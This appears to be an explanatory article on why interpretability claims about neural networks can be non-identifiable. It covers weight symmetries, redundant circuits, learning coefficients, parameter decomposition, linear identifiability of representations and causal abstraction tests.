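# Non-identifiability of mechanisms as a limit on interpretability claims

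## What it means for a mechanism to be identifiable

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the calculations inside it. They often conclude that a particular part of the network does a particular job. For example, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named some parts of a small language model "name mover heads" because, in their experiments, those parts copied a name from earlier in the sentence to the output.

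Even well-run experiments can fit two conflicting claims about a mechanism equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when enough evidence would leave only one possible value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to interpretability and examines whether mechanisms are identifiable. A mechanism here is an algorithm (the "what") together with the place in the network where it runs (the "where"), and both must be determined.

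### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long calculation containing two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are intermediate results that change with the input.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Each layer adds to that list, so the final list is the original input plus every layer's contribution. This running total is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as components that read from it and write to it. Attention heads carry information between positions, so a head at the last word can retrieve information about a name ten words back. Multi-layer perceptron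 (MLP) layers work on one position at a time, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says they often transform features or retrieve facts. If h is the residual stream entering a layer, the layer first computes h′ = h + Attention(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can examine what a single head added.

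Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification (IOI), a task simple enough to trace through the model's parts. The model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict the next word, "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

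To find out what a component does, researchers change it and watch how the model's output changes. Ablation replaces the component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value, so they used averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), ablating to zero and substituting values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

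An interchange intervention is a more specific test, in which the researcher runs the network on one sentence but gives a component the value it had on another. Suppose the model answers "Mary" on the first sentence, and the second ends "Mary gave a drink to", so its right answer is "John". If giving one head its value from the second sentence changes the model's answer to "John", that head carries information about which name to produce.

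A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour. For example, the published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has 26 attention heads. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated.

### The definition, and two weights that multiply

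The statistical idea of identifiability developed in economics. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, considered a market in which an observer sees only prices and quantities. Each observation is the point where a demand line crosses a supply line. Both lines shift from period to period, and infinitely many pairs of slopes would produce the same scatter of points, so collecting more points does not help determine the true slopes.

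Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, defined identifiability in a general form. Two settings of a model's parameters are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for everything an observer could record. A setting is identifiable if no other setting in the model is equivalent to it. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *identification*, add a definition that matters a good deal for interpretability: a function of the parameters is identifiable if every equivalent setting gives it the same value, even when the parameters themselves are not identifiable.

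A network with two weights in a row is enough to see how this works:

f(x) = w₁ · w₂ · x

Suppose someone tries many inputs and finds that the output is always six times the input. The weights (2, 3) fit this result, as do (1, 6), (12, ½), (−2, −3) and every other pair whose product is 6. Testing more inputs cannot distinguish these pairs, because they all compute the same function. The evidence therefore identifies the product but not the individual weights. The pairs form an equivalence class, the set of explanations that the permitted evidence cannot distinguish.

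Rothenberg proved that, under mild conditions, a setting is identifiable among its near neighbours exactly when the information matrix has a nonzero determinant. This matrix measures how sensitive the distribution of the observations is to small changes in the parameters. If the outputs carry a little random noise, then at the weights (2, 3) the matrix is proportional to one with rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), whose determinant is 9 × 4 − 6 × 6 = 0. The determinant is zero because raising w₁ by a tiny percentage and lowering w₂ by the same percentage has no visible effect.

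Extra information can determine the weights fully or narrow the possibilities. If someone also learns that the weights sum to 5, only (2, 3) and (3, 2) remain. Each pair is now identifiable among its neighbours, but not overall. Reading the intermediate activation determines which pair the network uses. The network computes w₁ · x first and then multiplies the result by w₂, so at x = 1 the intermediate activation is 2 if the weights are (2, 3) and 3 if they are (3, 2).

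In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a less trivial version of the same point. They studied small noisy networks that compute parity (whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones) and supposed that an experimenter could not record some units. Recordings of the other units, however long, depend on the hidden units only through the product of the hidden units' reliabilities. Directly setting the value of one hidden unit once is enough to distinguish networks that share the same product.

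Calling a network identifiable or not makes little sense without saying what evidence counts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines identifiability for an interpretability task, which consists of the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the smallest error, up to symmetries that everyone agrees to ignore. When at least one explanation answers all the questions perfectly, adding questions can shrink the set of explanations that do so but not enlarge it.

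### Nothing is hidden

An economist never sees the demand curve directly, but someone studying an open neural network can read every weight, record any activation, overwrite any component, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. Few sciences allow this much access to what they study, as *The Dead Salmons* points out. Reading the weights would quickly resolve the puzzle about (2, 3) and (1, 6).

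The weights are beyond dispute, but the description of what they do remains undetermined. A description such as "this head moves names" summarizes what many weights do together, so it has to leave things out. The full list of weights is useless as an explanation. Disagreement begins when two people summarize the weights differently and both summaries pass the test.

Two descriptions can differ without conflicting, since one may be more detailed or answer a different question. Méloux and colleagues therefore count two explanations as incompatible only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

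Researchers with unlimited access to a network can sometimes keep experimenting until only one description is left, but this can require too many experiments to be practical. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and when He and colleagues tested subsets exhaustively, they restricted themselves to the 14 most influential heads, which still have 16,384 subsets. In other cases, more experiments can't single out one description because the network contains two mechanisms where the researcher is looking for one.

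### Four sources of non-uniqueness

The simplest source of non-identifiability is different weights computing the same function, as in the two-weight example. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) has a two-layer case in which the output fixes only α² + β², so the equivalent weights form a circle, a different curve from the one in that example. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones to zero, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that in many cases typical weights have no equivalents except those produced by reordering or rescaling the neurons. Researchers can still read the weights of a particular model, but a claim is weaker if it depends on a feature of those weights that an equivalent set would lack.

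Non-uniqueness can also arise when different algorithms have the same input-output behaviour. For example, Wang and colleagues describe the IOI task by two rules. One predicts whichever name is not the subject of the last clause. The other lists the names so far, removes any that appear twice, and outputs what remains. The rules agree on every sentence in Wang and colleagues' data, but they give different results on "When Mary and John reached Mary's house, John gave a drink to". Both names appear twice in that sentence, so the second rule has no name left to output, while the first still gives Mary. A test restricted to the original sentences could not show which rule the model follows.

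Sometimes no choice of inputs is enough to tell two mechanisms apart by their outputs. He and colleagues constructed a network with feedback loops and a one-way chain that have the same output probabilities for every input at the delay when the answer arrives. Observing the output at that delay therefore can't show which mechanism produced it, but recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

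Different models can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares model families of around a billion parameters and argues that "what is the circuit for capability X" is a badly formed question, much like asking for "the protein for vision" when vertebrates, octopuses and insects see using different proteins. This is an objection to assuming that models share a single circuit for a capability, and each model could still have a definite mechanism of its own.

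Within a single network, several different sets of components may each be sufficient for the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is A OR B, so the network returns its input by two routes. Suppose a circuit counts as sufficient if the output still equals X when every component outside the circuit is set to zero. Then {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass, and only the empty circuit fails. A preference for smaller circuits rules out {A, B}, but no rule can choose between {A} and {B} without relying on their labels, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

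Forcing A and B to 1 one at a time, while the input is 0, shortens the list of candidate circuits. If a circuit that leaves out a component is correct, forcing that component should have no effect.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
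| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every column, so the extra columns resolve the earlier tie over which circuit responds to interventions as the network does. They do not identify a single component that the behaviour depends on, because there isn't one. Either A or B is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. Someone who knew the result of every possible intervention would still find two smallest sufficient sets, and would have no more reason to say "A implements the behaviour" than "B implements the behaviour".

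Redundancy of this kind also makes simple ablation misleading. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested one component at a time might conclude that neither matters. Real networks can also exhibit self-repair, in which later parts compensate for the ablated one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) rightly distinguishes this compensation from the existence of several working circuits, since B in the OR gate does the same thing whether or not A is present. Such ties also occur in networks that were not built to contain them. In a tiny network trained on a two-input logic function, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly.

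Even when everyone agrees on the components, the same activations may support several interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Checking how the next layer uses the neuron may settle the question if that layer's response depends only on whether the activation is above a single threshold. But a network that computes "exactly one of the two" can use all three values, and then the neuron is better described as a counter, because OR and AND each merge two values that the network has to distinguish.

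### Instability and incompleteness

An analysis is unstable if it gives different results when its data or settings change slightly. Instability can be a symptom of non-identifiability, since a method may pick a different explanation each time when several fit the data equally well. It can also come from having too little data. To distinguish identification problems from sampling error, Koopmans supposed that the observer already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample supplies. Any uncertainty that would still remain is an identification problem, and the rest is sampling error.

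He and colleagues define a distance D\* from the actual mechanism to the nearest one that would make a claim false, measured as information gained per trial. If D\* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. If D\* is positive, a procedure that is sure to establish a true claim needs on average at least log(1/α)/D\* trials, where α is the tolerated chance of error. With α at 0.05 and D\* at 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials. A researcher who stops at 30 may well get different answers from run to run, even though the claim is identifiable.

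Finding the same circuit on every run is weak evidence that it is the only one. Given an OR gate with inputs A and B, a search that always tests A first and stops at the first circuit that works will return {A} every time, even though {B} also works.

An incomplete explanation is different from a non-identifiable one. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI behaviour through attention heads and left the MLP layers for future work, while reporting that the model could no longer do the task once they ablated every MLP layer after the first. Their account is therefore incomplete, but someone could add the MLP layers without contradicting its claims about the heads, whereas a rival explanation would have to replace part of it.

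In practice, the two are hard to tell apart in a single study. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that finds that a certain MLP layer retrieves facts about Paris. The finding may be correct but cover only one of several routes to the answer, and the experiment that located the first route was not designed to look for a second.

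## What the mathematics says about weights and symmetries

Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have studied one source of non-identifiability, which is that different weights can compute the same function. For some networks, they can list every equivalent set of weights. These sets are related by symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same on every input.

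### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Swapping neurons 5 and 9 of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the next layer's input unchanged. A layer of n neurons has n! such orderings, so the label "neuron 5" need not refer to the same neuron in equivalent networks. Researchers who compare two trained networks therefore have to match up their neurons first.

ReLU neurons can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves its contribution to the next layer unchanged. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 has an activation of 1 on an input of 1, and adds 3 to the next layer. With c = 10, the three numbers become 20, −10 and 0.3. The activation is now 10, but the neuron still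 adds 3. The size of the activation is therefore arbitrary, although the neuron switches on at an input of 0.5 in both versions.

This rescaling is exact for ReLU but not for GELU, the smooth function that GPT-2 uses. Many newer models have gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of numbers together and allow a similar rescaling. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that in Llama-style models one can scale up the ungated set and scale down the output weights to match.

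### Inside an attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K set how much the head takes from each position, while the value matrix V and the output matrix O set what it takes and what it adds to the residual stream. If a and b are the residual stream at two positions, written as rows of numbers, the head scores the pair by multiplying a's query, aQ, by b's key, bK:

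score = (aQ)(bK)ᵀ = a (QKᵀ) bᵀ

In a head of width 64, every query and key is a list of 64 numbers. If Q is replaced with QM and K with K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, where M is any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, the product in the score becomes QM · M⁻¹Kᵀ, which equals QKᵀ.

A head of width 2 shows how this affects an interpretation. If the query is (3, 0) and the key is (2, 5), the score is 3 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 6, all from the first coordinate. If M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (3, 3) and the key becomes (−3, 5), so the score is −9 + 15 = 6. The first coordinate now lowers the score and the second raises it, although the head behaves exactly as before.

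The value and output matrices have the same freedom as the query and key matrices. The head outputs a weighted sum of terms bVO, and replacing V with VM and O with M⁻¹O leaves each term unchanged for any invertible M. Each pair's 64 × 64 matrix has 4,096 entries, so a head has 8,192 free dimensions. In GPT-2 small, that is 1/24 of a head's 196,608 weights, excluding biases, and the 144 heads together have about 1.18 million free dimensions. Counts that allow only rotations are lower. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) gives d(d − 1)/2 for a head of width d, or 2,016 for each of the two pairs at width 64.

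*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem that identifies all the symmetries of a single attention layer. If two layers give the same output for every possible input sequence, they have the same number of heads, and their weights differ only by the order of the heads and two invertible matrices per head. The theorem requires the weight matrices to have full rank and no two heads to have the same QKᵀ, conditions that almost all weights satisfy. No comparable theorem exists for a whole deep transformer, so there may be further symmetries that involve several layers at once.

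Many recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which leaves much less freedom in their queries and keys. RoPE splits the 64 numbers in each query or key into 32 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation between Q and Kᵀ, so M and M⁻¹ cancel only if applying M before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. Tran and colleagues proved that the only matrices that meet this condition rotate and scale each plane separately. That takes two numbers per plane, which leaves 64 free dimensions instead of 4,096. RoPE does not act on values, so V and O keep all 4,096 free dimensions.

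Engineers already use the value-output freedom. *GaugeQuant* (2026) searches for value-output rotations that make a model easier to store at low precision. It does not use query-key rotations because RoPE permits too few of them to help. In models where several query heads share one key-value head, those query heads must also share a rotation.

### Rotating the residual stream

One could also apply an invertible matrix to the whole residual stream, provided every component's reading and writing weights change to compensate. For a stream 768 numbers wide, this would give 768² = 589,824 free dimensions.

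Normalisation removes about half of these symmetry dimensions. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each component uses it, and a common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotations and reflections preserve that size but stretching does not, which leaves 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 dimensions. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which one must first fold into the next layer's weights. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. A rotation generally changes that average, so, as Tran and colleagues note, the symmetry holds for LayerNorm models only after one rewrites their weights in a different form.

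| Change to the weights | Size of the freedom | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder a layer's neurons | n! orderings | What each neuron does |
| Rescale a ReLU neuron | One positive number per neuron | When it is active, and what it adds to the next layer |
| Insert a matrix between Q and K | 4,096 dimensions at width 64, or 64 with RoPE | Attention scores |
| Insert a matrix between V and O | 4,096 dimensions at width 64 | What the head writes |
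| Rotate the residual stream (RMSNorm) | 294,528 dimensions at width 768 | Lengths and angles of vectors in the stream |

The products QKᵀ and VO are the natural things to study in a head because they do not depend on M or its counterpart. With RoPE, each distance between tokens has its own query-key product. Rotating the residual stream changes the entries of these products but preserves their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions.

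### When the function determines the weights

In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved the first strong positive result, for networks with one hidden layer and the S-shaped activation function tanh. If no smaller network computes the same function, the function determines the weights up to the order of the neurons and their signs. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. Charles Fefferman extended the result to deeper tanh networks in 1994, under some conditions on the weights.

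In 2020 David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed how to reconstruct a ReLU network from its outputs. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined along creases, and each crease marks the inputs where some neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron's crease is straight, while a second-layer neuron's crease bends where it crosses a first-layer crease, because the neuron's input changes slope there. Someone who can query the network can locate the creases, use the bends to sort the neurons into layers, and then solve for the weights, up to order and scale. The method works only if the creases of every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers cross somewhere. In the same year Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that a ReLU architecture has some identifiable weight settings whenever no layer is wider than the one before it.

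*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* extends this to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units. The functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways to vary the function, is therefore at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, and some weights reach this maximum. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters and a maximum functional dimension of 10, because each hidden neuron's scale accounts for one parameter. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not weights. Within each architecture, the theorem guarantees only that the identifiable weights fill a region of positive volume, which could be small.

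Other regions of weight space have hidden symmetries, which are ways to change the weights, beyond reordering and rescaling neurons, that leave the network's function the same. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) showed that the amount of redundancy varies across weight space. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) then described several causes, such as a neuron that never switches on, or two neurons in neighbouring layers that are never on together.

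Someone reading weights could easily misinterpret two neurons that are never on together. Let a = ReLU(x − 1) and b = ReLU(−x), and let c = ReLU(b − 3a) in the next layer. Changing the weight of −3 to −300, or to 0, has no effect on any output, because a is positive only when x is above 1, and there b is already 0, so c would be 0 anyway. Someone who looked only at the weight might conclude that a suppresses c.

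Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are by drawing 5,000 random sets of weights for each of several small architectures. At depth 4, the share with full functional dimension was 25% at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. At depth 6, it was 1%, 3% and 5% for the same widths. Their method can underestimate functional dimension, so the true shares may be higher. They also tested only untrained networks far smaller than any language model. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a deep ReLU network is identifiable just because its architecture allows it.

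Even after every superfluous neuron is removed, a network's function may not determine its weights. *Most ReLU Networks* constructs an open set of weights for which removing any neuron would change the function, but the weights can still vary continuously while the function stays the same.

All these theorems also assume exact agreement on every possible input. Interpretability researchers normally compare outputs on a finite dataset, where far more settings of the weights give the same outputs.

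### Singular models and the learning coefficient

Rothenberg's test checks whether the Fisher information matrix has a zero determinant. It detects continuous symmetries such as the one behind the weights (2, 3), but it requires the matrix to have the same rank at all nearby parameter settings, and neural networks often violate that condition.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and outputs w³x. At w = 0 the output has zero slope in w, so the Fisher information is zero, which suggests that w is not identifiable. But w is identifiable there, because no other value gives an output of zero for every x. Statisticians call a model singular when different parameters can give the same distribution or when the information matrix loses rank, and they need a tool other than that matrix to measure the freedom in such models.

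Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory supplies one, the learning coefficient λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. The coefficient measures how quickly this volume shrinks as ε falls towards zero:

λ = limit of d log V(ε) / d log ε as ε → 0

If V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, then λ = 1, and if it shrinks in proportion to √ε, then λ = ½. A lower λ means more of the nearby weights are nearly as good.

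Two losses, each with two weights, show the difference. The first loss is w₁² + w₂². The region where it is below ε is a disc of radius √ε, with area πε, so λ = 1.

Now take the network f(x) = w₁w₂x and suppose the correct output is always zero. Up to a constant, the loss is w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The best settings form a cross made of the two axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is below ε is

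V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

The logarithm grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, so the square root determines the limit and λ = ½. If ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 and the region around the cross by a factor of only about 7.

Twice the learning coefficient λ acts as an effective number of parameters, which is 2 for the disc and 1 for the cross. The more familiar method is to compute the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This gives 2 for the disc but 0 at the centre of the cross, where every second derivative is zero. λ equals half the Hessian's rank only where the loss is locally a sum of squares.

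### Using degeneracy to choose the parts

A learning coefficient is a single number, so it cannot show which parts of a network do what. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) tried to use the theory to choose units of analysis. They reasoned that if many sets of weights implement the same function, a description that is the same for all of them should be easier to interpret.

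Bushnaq and colleagues first had to change the standard coefficient. They replaced the training loss with a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between a modified network's outputs and the original's, because two networks can have equal training loss while making different mistakes. They also stopped taking ε to zero, since a trained network contains noise that isn't worth explaining. Their example is a loss of c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. With c = 0.1, the quartic term dominates when the loss is well above 0.0001, and the coefficient is about ¼. Far below that level, the quadratic term dominates and the coefficient is about ½. The effective number of parameters therefore depends on how much error one tolerates. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem, though they suggest using the variation between training runs.

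"Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies three structures that let a network's weights change without changing its output: linearly dependent activations, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLU neurons that switch on for the same data. For example, if one neuron's activation is always twice another's on the data, the next layer can increase its weight on the smaller activation by 2t and reduce its weight on the larger by t, and the total stays the same. The question of which neuron supplies the signal then has no answer. The paper proposes the Interaction Basis, a set of coordinates for each layer that removes the freedom caused by dependent activations and gradients. The evidence that these coordinates give sparser interactions was preliminary.

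In 2025 the same research programme moved from activations to weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which cites work on degeneracy as its direct inspiration, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. If removing a component doesn't affect the output on some inputs, that component is a degenerate direction for those inputs, so APD searches for components that are each needed on as few inputs as possible.

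APD required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more scalable version, which builds each weight matrix from rank-one matrices and trains a second network to predict which of them matter on each input. Each rank-one matrix reads one direction of the activations and writes one direction. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another method from this period, which reconstructs gradients instead of weights.

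In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a full language model this way. The model was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 non-embedding matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 were active at each token.

The main change was a stricter test of which components are irrelevant. Removing any combination of the supposedly irrelevant components, fully or partially, must leave the output intact, whereas a weaker test would only remove them all at once. The weaker test would pass a fake decomposition that invents a separate component for each training input, each reproducing the right output on that input alone, even though this is a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The fake fails the stricter test because leaving in some of the other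 components interferes with the output. Since trying every combination is infeasible, the training procedure searches for the most damaging ones.

The result falls well short of that standard. With only the important pieces switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. The search for damaging combinations also succeeds if it runs long enough, with divergence from the original outputs rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

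The method also finds different pieces each time. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with a different random seed and matched each piece to its closest counterpart, the average similarity of the directions was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is identical and untrained pieces score 0.13. Transcoders, which imitate a layer's outputs with a sparse set of features, scored 0.81 with their usual training, but they reproduced the model's behaviour less well for a given number of active parts. The low score could mean that the training procedure is imperfect, or that many decompositions are equally good. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all faithful to the network.

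*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by decomposing only what the network uses on a chosen set of data. This makes the method more practical for a specific question, but whether the decomposition is unique remains a separate problem.

### Representations that agree up to a linear map

A language model's final representation, the list of numbers it uses to score possible next tokens, is much better determined than its weights. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, for a large family of models, this representation is identifiable up to a linear map.

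The family contains models that assign probabilities in the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for each possible output, such as a token. The proof is short. Pick a reference output y₀ and compare its log probability with that of another output:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose a second model, with representation f′ and output vectors g′, gives the same probabilities as the first. Then (g(y) − g(y₀))ᵀf(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))ᵀf′(x) for every input x and output y. If f(x) has M numbers, choosing M outputs gives M such equations, which combine into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). The columns of L are the differences g(y) − g(y₀), and the columns of L′ are the corresponding differences for g′. If L is invertible, then f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same matrix for every input.

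L is invertible only if the differences between output vectors point in enough independent directions, and the inputs must meet a similar requirement. Researchers call this the diversity condition. GPT-2 easily meets it on the output side because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. An image classifier with 10 classes and 512 dimensions cannot meet it, because 10 output vectors give at most nine independent differences, which leaves at least 503 directions unconstrained.

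If a linear probe (a weighted sum of a representation's coordinates) can read a piece of information from one of two such models, some linear probe can read it from the other. However, a linear map can change lengths and angles, so one model may represent two concepts in perpendicular directions while an exactly equivalent model does not. The theorem covers only the last representation, and identifying earlier layers remains an open problem.

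Real models never match exactly, and the result can fail when they match only approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, constructed pairs of models whose outputs are arbitrarily close but whose representations have almost no linear relationship. They gave all the output vectors the same length, assigned them to different labels in the second model, and moved the representations so that each one still pointed towards the vector for its input's correct label. They then lengthened the output vectors, which made both models more confident. As the length went from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear correlation between their representations never rose above 0.001.

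Two models can have a small KL divergence and still arrange their representations differently, because KL divergence gives little weight to outputs to which both models assign very low probability. For a photo of a cat, both models may give "cat" nearly all the probability but differ greatly in how likely they make "chair" relative to "spaceship". That difference barely affects the divergence, but the arrangement of the representations depends on it.

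Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. This is weaker evidence than the construction because the two networks' outputs were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 despite similar accuracy, and because the experiment used a two-dimensional representation for ten classes.

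A stricter distance does guarantee similar representations. It compares log probabilities, so unlikely outputs count too. The dissimilarity between representations, which runs from 0 to about 1, is at most 2M times this distance, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 768 dimensions, this bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.00065. In experiments on artificial data, however, wider networks had more similar representations.

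### Claims about coordinates and claims about functions

The results on symmetry most weaken claims about individual coordinates inside an attention head. "The third query dimension detects plurals" could be true of a downloaded model and false of a copy that someone has rotated to compress it, even though the two behave identically. Comparisons of raw sizes can also differ between models that behave identically. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c scales their gradients in opposite directions. Ranking heads by the size of those gradients can therefore give different results for the same function.

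These symmetries don't affect claims about what a whole attention head does. For example, Wang and colleagues' name mover heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. Attending depends on the attention scores and copying depends on what the head writes, and neither changes when a symmetry changes Q, K, V and O. Claims about MLP neurons are also fairly safe if they describe when a neuron is active and what it contributes, and don't rely on its index or scale. This is because applying a ReLU or GELU to each neuron separately rules out most ways of mixing neurons.

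Weights can still be informative if we measure a quantity that is the same for all equivalent weights. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) derives one such quantity, which measures how strongly a head can respond to rotary position encoding. It can be computed without running the model and predicts moderately well how strongly each head acts as an induction head, a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74 in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

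Researchers can test their claims with little effort by inserting random invertible matrices into a model's heads, checking that the outputs have not changed, and repeating the analysis. If the conclusion changes, it depended on the coordinates. An explanation that passes this test may still not be unique. In the OR gate with inputs A and B, for example, what each component does is well defined, but A and B remain tied as explanations of the output.

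## Fitting an algorithm to a network

Instead of interpreting a network's weights one by one, researchers can test whether it behaves as if it were running a proposed algorithm. Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind this test. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and chooses an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into those variables. The researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and compares the outputs. If the outputs agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, and researchers often say the network implements it.

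### One intervention on an equality task

A common test case is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), and answers yes when B₁ = B₂.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a hand-built ReLU network for this task. A simplified version, with inputs of 0 or 1, has four neurons in its first layer:

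a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), c = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), d = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum a + b is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and c + d works the same way for the second pair. The rest of the network computes |(a + b) − (c + d)|, where 0 means yes. The proposed alignment map assigns a and b to B₁, and c and d to B₂.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Here B₁ takes its value from the source, and everything else comes from the base.

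| | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | B₁ true, B₂ false: no | a + b = 0, c + d = 1, output 1: no |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | B₁ false | a = 1, b = 0 |
| Base, with B₁ from the source | B₁ false, B₂ false: yes | a + b = 1, c + d = 1, output 0: yes |

The algorithm and the network agree, so this pair of inputs counts as a success. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which they agree. With two possible answers, guessing scores about 50%.

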